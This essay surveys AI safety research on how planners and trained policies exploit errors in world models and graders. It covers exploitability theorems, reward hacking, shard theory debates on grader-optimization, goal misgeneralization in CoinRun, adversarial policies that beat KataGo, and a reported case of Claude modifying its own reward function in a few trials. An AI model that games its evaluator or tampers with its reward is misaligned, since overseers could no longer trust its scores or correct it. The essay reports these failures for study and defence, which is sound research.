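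Replanning every few actions hides much of the problem. On Wall, when the agent could make a second plan and each search stopped after 10 rounds, it succeeded 88 percent of the time without the check and 89 percent with it. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual returns on a task that requires swinging a two-part pendulum upright, and attributes this to a short planning horizon and replanning at every step. On Cube, the check raised success from 70 to 81 percent even with replanning.

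### Why almost any imperfect model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a good enough world model could rule out exploitation. It compares two models, the true one $T$ and the learned one $T'$, and writes $J_T(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect if $T$ is correct. A policy here is any rule for choosing actions, including a planner. The pair of models is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

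$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

A learned model is exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of two policies. For example, suppose a warehouse robot does better going around by the wall than driving down the aisle, but the learned model rates the aisle higher because it underestimates the risk from the forklift.

The main theorem covers sets of policies that include at least one policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. On such a set, a learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies as the true model does, or one of the two models gives every policy the same value. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the reward under one model and lowers it under the other, the models disagree about whether the policy with that change is better than the policy with the opposite change. If no such change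 exists for any policy, and neither model gives every policy the same value, the two models must rank all policies the same way.

Two different rankings of policies must, by definition, disagree about some pair. The theorem adds that they must rank at least one pair in opposite orders, so the disagreements cannot all be ties in one model but not the other. This holds even when the set contains only nearly optimal policies, so training a better agent does not avoid the problem. But the theorem shows only that such a pair exists. The difference in reward may be tiny, and a planner may never encounter that pair.

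Joar Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking the same way in 2022, with two reward functions in place of two world models. They proved a similar impossibility result for large sets of policies, but showed that for finite sets, apart from degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect reward function that never reverses the true ranking of any two policies. Such a function exists because a policy's total reward changes in proportion to the reward function, so one can adjust the function gradually until the first pair of policies ties, and stop there.

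This guarantee does not hold for world models. Total reward depends on their probabilities in a more complicated way, and probabilities must be positive and add up to one, so the adjustment may never produce a tie. The paper proves this with a task that has two states and three policies. The guarantee fails there only because every possible world model ranks the three policies correctly, so no imperfect ranking exists. The example therefore does not show that exploitation is unavoidable when an agent chooses among a few policies, and the paper does not settle when such an agent is safe.

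### How far ahead a planner can safely look

The same paper offers a positive result for people who can tolerate small reversals. It calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways and each prefers its favorite by more than $\varepsilon$. Let every step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the two models assign differently for any state and action. The planner's effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. If this horizon is no longer than

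$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

then no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ exists. The argument uses a known limit on how far the two models can differ about the value of any one policy. A reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ on both sides requires differences that add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, and within the safe horizon the models cannot differ that much.

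With $\varepsilon = 1$, the reward of one perfect step, a model with $\delta = 0.01$ is safe for 11 steps, and a model with $\delta = 0.0001$ is safe for 101. The safe horizon grows roughly with the square root of $\varepsilon/\delta$, so planning ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate.

The formula is hard to apply to robots. It depends on the model's worst error anywhere, including in situations the planner never reaches. It also treats a near miss as a complete error. If a push moves an object to one exact place and the model predicts a place one millimeter away, then $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$. The theory covers only worlds with a finite number of states and actions.

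A short planning horizon can also make distant goals harder to reach, even when the model's predictions are correct. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the world model with the real simulator. A planner that looked five steps ahead reached 92 percent of targets five steps away, but only 41 percent of those twenty steps away. Distance to the target is a poor guide when progress requires a detour, such as moving a gripper into position before grasping. With a learned model and distant goals, looking all the way to the goal raised success from 23 to 47 percent when the robot planned only once. A planner with an imperfect model must therefore accept some exploitation of the model's errors or give up many distant goals.

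### Policies exploit world models too

A policy can learn to exploit a world model's errors during training, so search at decision time cannot be the only cause of such exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. The policy was a linear function and did no search when it acted. It still learned to move in ways that stopped the model's monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

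Ha and Schmidhuber could vary the randomness of the model's predictions. With very little randomness, the policy survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the model, close to the maximum of 2,100, but only 193 in the real game, where random play lasts 210. With more randomness, it survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, because unpredictable errors are harder to exploit. Exploitation does not fully explain the result with the least randomness, though. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same work, the monsters in that model never fired whatever the policy did, so the policy had no danger to learn from.

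Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, found the same problem in a much larger game, where two teams of five heroes fight over towers. Kieto trained the policy only inside a world model and tested it in the real game against the built-in opponent. In early runs, it rose to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within six updates. No measurement inside the model closely tracked the collapse, including the reward, which kept suggesting progress. The real games showed that the model gave too much credit for safely gaining experience, so the policy was learning to stop fighting.

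The world model had been accurate on its original data, but on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many fallen towers as actually fell. Kieto fixed the problem by continually retraining the model on the policy's newest real games and penalizing the policy for moving far from its best version so far. These changes and a small change to the reward raised the win rate from 34 to 70 percent. All the wins came from one side of the map, the only side from which the built-in opponent can beat itself.

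The same problem occurs in robotics. *WoVR* (2026) describes a robot's grasp that succeeds in the world model but fails in reality, so training rewards the wrong movement. However, *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that policies often transferred well to a real robot even after training on some unrealistic predictions.

People can also correct a world model directly. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) shows a judge two predicted sequences and asks which is more realistic. A judge asked which does the task better may instead prefer an agent that reaches the exit of a maze by passing through a wall. Concentrating 1,600 judgments of realism where the model was least certain raised its accuracy in mazes of ten by ten cells from 88 to 97 percent. The judges were simulated, however, and real people make more mistakes.

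### What search adds when the system acts

Learned policies and planners exploit model errors at different times. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that planning uses the model's predictions to choose the next action, whereas training a policy in the model builds the model's errors into the policy. Correcting the model improves a planner immediately, but a policy keeps the errors it learned until it is retrained. However, a planner also runs a new search in every situation, including untested ones, and each search can find new errors to exploit.

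Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, measured the effect of this extra search. They took robot-control policies trained with a world model, restored a simulator to 1,800 saved states, and compared the policy alone with a planner that used the same world model. The policy alone succeeded from 746 of these states and failed from 1,054. The planner succeeded from 25 of the states where the policy had failed, but failed from 31 where the policy had succeeded, so search reduced the total number of successes by six.

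Tran and Yu then let the planner overrule the policy only when its predicted advantage was large. They ran the policy's action sequence through the model several times and required an advantage of more than twice the variation in predicted reward. With this rule, the planner turned 44 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures. Even among the tenth of decisions where the predicted advantage was largest relative to that variation, the planned action gave a better real result than the policy's action only 42 percent of the time.

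Search was more useful during training than when the agent was acting. In final tests without search, policies trained on experience gathered with the selective planner succeeded 53 percent of the time on three difficult tasks, compared with 32 percent for policies trained with an unrestricted planner and 8 percent for a standard agent trained without a planner. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that modern planners that search when they act can match or beat agents that use the model only for training.

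In these tests, model exploitation makes a system less effective, since a plan that depends on a false prediction usually fails. The main danger is an accident, whereas early AI safety theory was concerned with the skillful pursuit of a bad goal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention a robotaxi that kept driving with a pedestrian trapped underneath because it had no model of that situation. This looks more like an ordinary gap in the model than an error the planner exploited. Correcting a world model prevents such accidents, but it also makes the planner better at achieving its objective, even if that objective is wrong.

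How much harm a search does also depends on how far it strays from familiar behavior. The cross-entropy method in the Wall tests scored 9,000 action sequences per plan and moved steadily toward whatever the model rated highest. Alrasheed and colleagues instead had a robot policy propose eight actions and let the world model choose among them, which raised success on 16 tasks from 65 to 77 percent. This kind of search can exploit only the world model's errors about the actions the policy proposes. More proposals help only when the selection is reliable, as with best-of-n for language models, and *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) confirmed this for robots.

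## The shard theory argument against maximizing a score

A planner runs into its evaluator's errors because it looks for the highest score, so the usual remedies are a better evaluator or a narrower search. Proponents of shard theory question whether a capable agent has to look for a high score at all. Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, developed the theory to explain how people come to have values. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) applied it to AI in the essay series *Shard Theory*.

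### How reward shapes values

A shard is an influence on decisions that is formed by past rewards and activated by certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke. After many such events, the person tends to seek out friends in similar situations.

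Nobody in this story has to want reward itself, and Turner thinks the same is true of AI, where reward adjusts the network. If a robot gets reward for picking up trash, training strengthens the computations that recognized the trash, approached it and put it away. The robot may then go after trash without having any goal related to reward. On AXRP in 2023, Pope similarly said that developers trained the language model GPT-4 by minimizing prediction error, but that minimizing it is not GPT-4's goal.

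A single value may consist of thousands of small rules. Turner imagines a person who values candy. One rule makes the person reach for candy in plain view. Another makes the person plan how to get candy when hungry, low on sugar and able to get some. A third makes the person's mouth water at the word "candy", though the person would still value candy without this rule.

Pope described values as influencing which plans come to mind and ranking the plans that do. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building thinks first of firefighters carrying her out. An explosion that throws her body clear would also get her out, but probably no one would think of it.

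Reward does not fully explain behavior, even in rats. In one experiment that Pope discussed, researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected the rats with a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats immediately went to the sprayer, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Pope explains this by proposing that genes can attach value to something an animal has only learned to predict.

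Turner has also withdrawn a 2022 argument that an AI agent's values would form before it learned what reward was, making reward unlikely to become its main goal. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Turner now considers reward-seeking AI more likely than before, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it by itself.

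### Why an agent that wants high marks looks for mistakes

Turner and Garrett Baker, in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), criticize a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and train the actor to aim for plans that the grader rates highly. Turner calls this grader-optimization, and argues against it as follows:

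1. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each step, there are $10^{20}$ plans of twenty steps.
2. Any grader that people can build will overrate some of these plans.
3. The actor's only aim is a high grade, so it prefers a plan that fools the grader to a plan that makes diamonds whenever the first gets the higher grade.
4. A more capable actor understands the grader better and finds such plans more easily.
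5. The design therefore works only if the grader is right about every plan the actor can think of.

Turner was about 95 percent confident that researchers would not train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 percent confident even for a somewhat smarter grader. Even if the grader were a group of enhanced humans who thought about each plan for 5,000 years, there are so many possible plans that at least one would impair them as they studied it and make them give it a huge score. A formula that counts the diamonds in existence 100 years from now fails more simply, because a plan can score well by producing many diamonds that exist only at that moment.

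Simple goals seem to be no safer than complex ones. Turner expects a superintelligent actor to exploit a grader for planting flowers or moving a strawberry too, and infers that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values. Turner credits Hubinger with an exception, which is that the actor cannot exploit a score that gives 1 to a single, exactly specified plan and 0 to all others. But people would have to know that plan already, and they want capable agents to find plans they couldn't have written.

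The argument is about what a trained agent aims at, not about whether its behavior is graded during training. An agent can be a grader-optimizer without tampering with a physical device. Someone whose only goal in life is to find the plan that they would rate as the most fun is a grader-optimizer, because a plan that tricked them into a high rating would satisfy that goal. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer.

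### Valuing diamonds instead

Now suppose training has produced an agent that values diamonds. It can have the same world model and planner, and it compares plans by how many diamonds they lead to. One possible plan is to build a system that persuades the agent it has found a wonderful way to make diamonds. The agent's world model predicts that this plan would leave the agent deluded and produce few diamonds, so the agent has no reason to pursue it.

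This depends on the agent's ability to think about its own thinking. Let $E(p)$ be the score the agent would give plan $p$ after examining it in detail, and let $s$ be the decision to examine $p$. For a plan that corrupts whoever studies it, $E(p)$ may be enormous while $E(s)$ is negative, because the agent foresees the corruption. Argmax scores every $p$, so it finds the enormous score. A reflective agent compares $s$ with other things it could think about and chooses one of those instead. A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argued that an argmax agent considers what would happen if it carried out each plan, but never what would happen if it chose plans by this method. If it did, it would predict that the method finds a plan that fools the grader, and would abandon the method.

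Turner's main example is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, she makes him care about doing what she would rate as hard work. At first he studies, because studying gets good ratings. As he learns more about her, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans involving the gym teacher rate slightly higher, so he spends less time studying and more time near the gym. Once he is much smarter, he may discover that writing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes his model of her give a rating of 10 million, while ordinary plans get 8 or 9.

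In the other version, she makes him care about working hard. He arrives at school, and his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that if he stays, he will daydream in math class and learn less, so he asks a friend about a homework problem and walks away. He uses a world model and makes a plan, but he never tries to find the plan he would rate highest.

This child can still make terrible mistakes. A critic pointed out that the child might read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking, and die. Turner agreed that the child could overrate such a plan. But this child would come upon the plan by accident, whereas the child who wants high evaluations searches for whatever his mother would overrate.

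Turner concludes that values steer the search and the search does not work against them. Values therefore don't need to be adversarially robust, meaning correct even on inputs designed to fool them. Turner expects that a pink-diamond fanatic and a white-diamond fanatic would both fill the world with diamonds if they became superintelligent, despite their different values. An AI that wants high evaluations of its diamond-making would not. An agent's values can even be bad in some situations without making it act badly overall. For example, a kind man who becomes abusive in one particular vacation home can know this about himself and stay away.

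### Planning with an evaluation

None of this makes planning safe. When a critic said that developers need the benefits of planning and will have to make it safe, Turner replied that planning is unavoidable and that he was not arguing against it. He added that shard theory does not offer the benefits of search without its risks, writing that "if you give value-child bad values, he will kill you".

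Millidge thought Turner had gone too far in rejecting evaluations of plans. An agent can sometimes copy existing behavior or, like AlphaZero, practice against itself millions of times. When it can do neither, it has to plan with a world model, and it can compare plans only with a learned reward function. Go programs plan against a reward that is exactly right. Millidge thought planning might still work with a learned reward, because Goodhart's law then resembles overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. Methods that limit overfitting should therefore help, especially if the agent has an estimate of how uncertain its reward function is.

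Turner answered that the essays did not oppose planning over a world model. Little dispute remains on that point, since the diamond-valuing agent also evaluates plans. Millidge's remedy works less well for very wide searches because, as Arbital explained, such searches favor plans whose uncertainty the agent has misjudged.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that the conflict remains but is hidden. The programmer has one idea of a diamond and the agent has learned another. When the agent finds a clever way to make what it counts as diamonds, the programmer thinks it is exploiting a loophole, though the agent sees no mistake. Turner replied to a similar objection that a difference in values is not an error in the agent's own evaluation, just as a child who prefers mocha to a parent's latte is not searching for flaws in the parent's taste. Turner's description is correct, but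 it doesn't help the programmer. Under shard theory, the agent has no incentive to deceive itself, but the designer still has to produce the right values.

### When steering looks like maximizing

Turner wrote a sketch of a program for an agent that steers by its values. It starts with a plan to do nothing and predicts how many diamonds will result. It then generates five changes to the plan and accepts the first that raises the predicted number, and repeats this until no change helps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found this surprising, because the program looks like an ordinary planner that climbs toward a higher score. With $w(p)$ as the predicted result of plan $p$, it selects changes that raise

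$$\text{diamonds}\big(w(p)\big)$$

while a grader-optimizer selects changes that raise

$$\text{grade}\big(w(p)\big)$$

where the grade is what the diamond-grader would output in the predicted future. Shah argued that each agent relies on a fallible model to notice when a plan is a trick. If the grader is good at noticing, the second agent may do no worse.

Turner answered that the two agents would also think of different plans. A businessman and an animal-welfare activist come up with different plans because of their histories, as well as grading the same plans differently. An agent that earned its reward by getting high grades has learned tricks for getting them and readily proposes to study how the grader works, while an agent that earned its reward by getting diamonds has no such habits.

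This is a plausible difference, but Shah pointed out that it depends on how training went, not on the agent's kind of motivation. For example, training might produce a child who values challenging work, enrolls in increasingly hard courses and gets worsening grades. Turner admitted to having only examples of the distinction between the two kinds of agent, and no satisfactory definition.

The argument requires the agent's habits to be very reliable, because a wide search turns up even rare bad ideas. To have only a 1 percent chance of meeting a change that fools its evaluation, an agent that considers a million changes would need such changes to be as rare as one in 100 million. Turner reports usually considering at most three plans in a planning session. If other people are similar, that would explain why human values seldom come under this kind of pressure, but we can infer little from it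 about an AI that considers millions.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, argued this point from human history. People are shard agents if anyone is, yet they fall into cults and destructive ideologies, some of which their founders arrived at while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would come across at least as many dangerous ideas. Turner replied that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts, but raised the estimate of how common dangerous ideas are.

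Dai also worried that an AI that maximizes would outcompete one that does not. Turner thought the opposite, because a maximizer has to spend effort guarding against plans that its own search finds and its evaluation wrongly scores highly. Who is right probably depends on the task, since wide search does better in chess, where the score is exact.

### Whether a diamond value would survive reflection

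Turner chose diamonds as a test goal in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) because they avoid the question of what future people want. The exercise counts as a success if the AI makes a lot of diamonds, even if it kills everyone. He proposes giving a pretrained model increasingly hard tasks, starting with walking to a diamond and progressing to winning simulated chess games and solving real mazes. Each task ends with a diamond nearby and a reward. Turner expects a strong diamond shard to form, along with other shards. Once the agent understands its own training, it should resist changes that would make it care less about diamonds, since those changes lead to fewer diamonds.

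Nate Soares of MIRI gave three reasons to expect failure. First, training only on diamonds produces a robot that moves toward diamonds and can't think much. Tasks hard enough to require thinking will also reward other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Second, the robot is likely to learn several related goals instead of the diamond goal, such as liking glittering things or being close to a diamond. Third, once the robot is smart enough to reflect, it has to settle conflicts among these aims, and small differences in how it does so could change the outcome completely. For example, most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one after another, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might conclude that distant people matter more than they had thought, or that nearby people matter less.

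Turner accepts that the diamond shard might not form properly, and calls this a main way the plan could fail. But the agent could have other aims alongside diamonds. Turner expects that if the agent mostly decides by counting diamonds when it begins to reflect, it will reject any compromise between its aims that leaves diamonds out. It might divide the future between several shards, making one kind of comet into diamonds and another into staples.

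That reply assumes that the diamond shard is in charge when the agent reflects. One reader doubted this, because the shards most closely tied to reflection might be those for doing science or gaining power. The agent might then come to see its other shards as mere urges, just as people who feel like eating ice cream whenever they see it don't usually conclude that eating it is a fundamental good. The reply also has a different goal from the one Soares was discussing, which was an AI that certainly optimizes for diamonds. MIRI posed that goal as a test of whether anyone can point an AI at a chosen target. Turner thinks a pure maximizer is a bad target, and wanted only an AI that makes many diamonds.

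Thane Ruthenis, another AI safety researcher, accepts that shards describe most people most of the time but thinks they are a stage of development. Suppose the hardworking child moves to a tropical island during a pandemic, with online lessons, an indulgent grandmother and the ocean outside. The situations that used to trigger his hard work are gone, so if he had only his learned habits, he would get nothing done until new ones formed. But he can notice what his habits have been for, adopt "working hard" as an explicit goal, and use his world model to foresee distractions and plan around them.

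Ruthenis argues that powerful AI systems will thoroughly study their own shards, work out what each is for, combine the results into one goal and maximize it. Goodhart's law then applies again, because the combined goal may differ badly from the shards it came from. A kind person with separate impulses against killing and toward cheering people up might turn them into a single doctrine of maximizing happiness and become an extremist. An AI with a shard for keeping humans around might decide that the shard served some more abstract purpose that doesn't need humans.

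In a related discussion, Turner objected that Ruthenis's planner had maximization built in from the start. Ruthenis answered that the planner takes the effort of thinking into account and so doesn't search every plan. This makes the agent less like AIXI but doesn't remove the danger of a badly summarized goal. The case for shard agents is therefore strongest for systems that act in situations like those they trained in, and weakest for systems that rewrite their goals in words.

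### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that an agent will get a lot of reward, so observing this doesn't distinguish them. Turner proposes offering the agent a choice between reward without the completed task and the completed task without reward. Turner's view fails if, after standard reinforcement learning, an agent takes the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal itself. Finding an unintended way to pass a test, such as writing the expected answers into a program, does not count against the view, since that agent may want to pass the test and not care about the reward. An agent's written reasoning is also inconclusive, because a phrase like "to get higher reward" could be a loose way of saying "to do well".

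The evidence so far favors Turner on this narrow point. Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude toward modifying its own reward function, and Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This low rate indicates that reward did not become the goal in that setting. The result doesn't show whether an agent with good values stays reliable when it searches hard.

Testing that requires keeping the agent's values fixed and letting it consider more and more plans. In the Wall tests, longer search led planners to replace good plans with false ones, even though they scored plans by how close they would get to the goal and did not seek high scores as such. But those planners could not reflect. Shard theory predicts that an agent with experience of its own failures, and free to decide how long to search, would learn to stop early or to distrust the later plans. If it still succeeded less often as its search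 budget grew, the critics would be right that enough steering amounts to maximizing.

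## Whether policies that do not search are safer

If a planner that steers hard enough amounts to a maximizer, developers might avoid the danger by building systems that don't plan when they act. The main argument that such systems are safer comes from Beren Millidge's 2022 Conjecture essay contrasting direct and amortized optimization. Millidge reads shard theory as mostly a description of amortized agents.

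### Millidge's argument

With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer finds the answer that scores highest on its objective, however strange that answer is. An amortized optimizer converges on the best estimate, given its training data, of which answers go with which problems. More computing power makes this estimate more accurate, but it doesn't favor answers that the data make improbable.

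In the earlier example, where one plan in 10,000 is disastrous, a planner that compares 100,000 plans almost certainly picks a disastrous one. A network trained to imitate randomly drawn plans would produce a disastrous one about once in 10,000 tries, and a larger network would only match that rate more closely. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to make AI safe. The model learned from text that people have already written, so a more accurate model would better imitate what people today would guess.

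Millidge infers that an amortized system should keep behaving much as it has before, whereas a planner with enough computing power can behave completely differently. If harmful acts are very improbable in the training data, better training should make the amortized system safer. The main remaining risk is that the network generalizes wrongly and gives harmful acts more probability than the data justify.

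Developers can shape only the reward function of an unlimited planner, but they can also choose the training data of an amortized system. Millidge adds that the errors of amortized systems shrink predictably as networks and datasets grow, so sudden jumps in ability are less likely. One reader replied that this pattern holds for data like the training data but may not hold in unfamiliar situations.

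Millidge was uncertain which kind of system would come first, but thought a mostly amortized hybrid was most likely because amortization saves so much computation.

### Where the data come from

The argument works best for a system that imitates a fixed and harmless dataset. Reinforcement learning has no such dataset, because the policy generates its own data by acting. Another reader pointed out that developers with more computing power would use it to collect more experience, which could eventually include whatever a direct optimizer would have found. Removing the harmful experience might then be as hard as removing harmful plans from a planner's options.

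Training can turn a policy into a very different one even if each round changes it only a little. Suppose that in one attempt out of 10,000, a policy uses a trick that fools the evaluator, and each round of training doubles the odds of the trick because it earns more reward than honest work. After 10 rounds the policy uses the trick 9 percent of the time, and after 20 rounds 99 percent. Kieto's game-playing policy drifted in a similar way when it learned to stop fighting.

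### Training a policy to copy a planner

The data can also come from a planner. AlphaZero's network learned to imitate its own tree search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the chess engine Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after each move. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million Lichess games. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single engine 8,864 days.

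The program predicts the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest value. This is a search one move deep that does not examine the opponent's replies. The program reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Few of the positions it met could have been in its training data, since nearly every chess game soon reaches a new position.

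Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs with and without search. Each puzzle in the table requires a sequence of correct moves.

| Program | Rating without tree search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without | Puzzles solved with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Copy of Stockfish, beside Stockfish itself | 2,299 | 2,711 | 95.4% | 99.8% |

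Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of its newer networks, which plays at grandmaster level without search. A policy can acquire most of a planner's skill, although search still adds several hundred rating points to each program.

A policy that imitates a planner can acquire the planner's faults in the same way. In the example with disastrous plans, suppose the policy were trained on the choices of a planner that compares 100,000 candidates. Nearly all of those choices would be disastrous, and a faithful imitator would repeat them. Staying near the training data protects people only if the data are safe.

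Copying a planner might teach a network to search internally. Millidge grants that running a direct optimizer inside the trained function may be the best way to solve some problems, and that developers could then overestimate their system's safety. Millidge thinks current networks would have difficulty running one, because a single forward pass has a fixed length and cannot branch as a tree search does, but notes that a search might also spread over several passes. One reader doubted that anyone knows what a network needs to run a direct optimizer.

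### When the situation is unfamiliar

The claim that a policy's abilities depend on its training data holds up better. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on Stockfish's preferred moves, then tested it on positions unlike any in its training data. In ordinary puzzles, it picked Stockfish's top move 70.5 percent of the time. On artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, it picked the top move 2 percent of the time and one of the top ten only 13.8 percent of the time. Yet 90 percent of its moves on those boards were legal, so it still mostly followed the rules even though its strategy had failed.

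The same researchers compared the network with an engine of nearly equal strength. In standard chess, the network finished 26 rating points behind Stockfish at a reduced skill setting, level 3. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, it fell 279 points behind the same engine, a gap at which the stronger side scores about five points in six. The engine works out its moves from the rules, so a new starting position affects it little. Against people on Lichess, the network's rating was about the same in both games, perhaps because people also rely on memorized openings.

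A third game, Horde, changes the goal. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde because its objective is checkmate, so Mészáros and colleagues used a version that supports the variant. The network, which had no objective to replace, kept playing mostly legal moves and won 107 of its 500 games, fewer than any of the engines.

In these tests the policy became less competent, which limits the harm it can do on purpose but can still cause accidents. A policy that stayed competent in new situations but pursued the wrong goal there would be stronger evidence against Millidge's argument.

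### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated it with policies that pick each move from the image on the screen. In the video game CoinRun, the agent runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skillfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

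An agent that runs to the end often hits the coin by accident, so the success rate alone can be misleading. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. It suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also built the keys-and-chests game that Barnett had proposed. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. In another experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in mazes and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went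 for the gem 89 percent of the time, so it had learned to pursue color rather than shape.

None of this requires the agent to search when it acts, and Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can happen without mesa-optimization. They trained a policy that chooses actions alongside a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers let the character pass through the final wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy kept running through it in all 114 cases, so the policy was not choosing actions by the critic's score. A planner that used this critic as its objective would have stopped at the wall and would also have ignored the coin.

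Training on more varied levels reduces goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, it became much rarer when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that a few unusual training levels may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. For example, suppose a mouse earns up to 1 point per maze for reaching cheese, which is in the corner in 99 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of the other mazes, so its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best may therefore stop with this policy. If the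 cheese is elsewhere in 90 percent of real mazes, and the mouse loses half a point in each of those, it loses 0.45 points per maze on average.

Their remedy is to train against an adversary that picks the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short. With $V(\pi;\theta)$ as the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in maze $\theta$, training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \left[ \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta) \right]$$

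If a mouse ignores the cheese, training puts it in mazes with the cheese far from the corner until it changes its behavior. Any policy within 0.02 of the best on this measure is also within 0.02 of the best possible reward in every mixture of mazes. The proof assumes that developers can train in the situations that reveal the problem and that the reward is correct there. In experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

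The wrong goals that policies learn are at least fairly predictable. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in small mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, and the scores predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the pairs not used to calculate them. Shape mattered more than color, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so the feature that a policy learns to pursue depends on the setup.

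Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences from its training history using a model with only a few parameters. This supports Millidge's hope that developers could describe a policy's behavior before deployment, although tiny mazes are an easy case.

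### Search as a defense

Search makes the Go program KataGo harder to defeat by trickery. KataGo combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting blind spots.

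The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo's network without search. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move (positions examined in its search tree), the attacker's win rate fell to 15 percent, and it could not win at 32 visits. An attacker that simulated KataGo's search properly won 88 percent of games at 8 visits but only 8 percent at 16.

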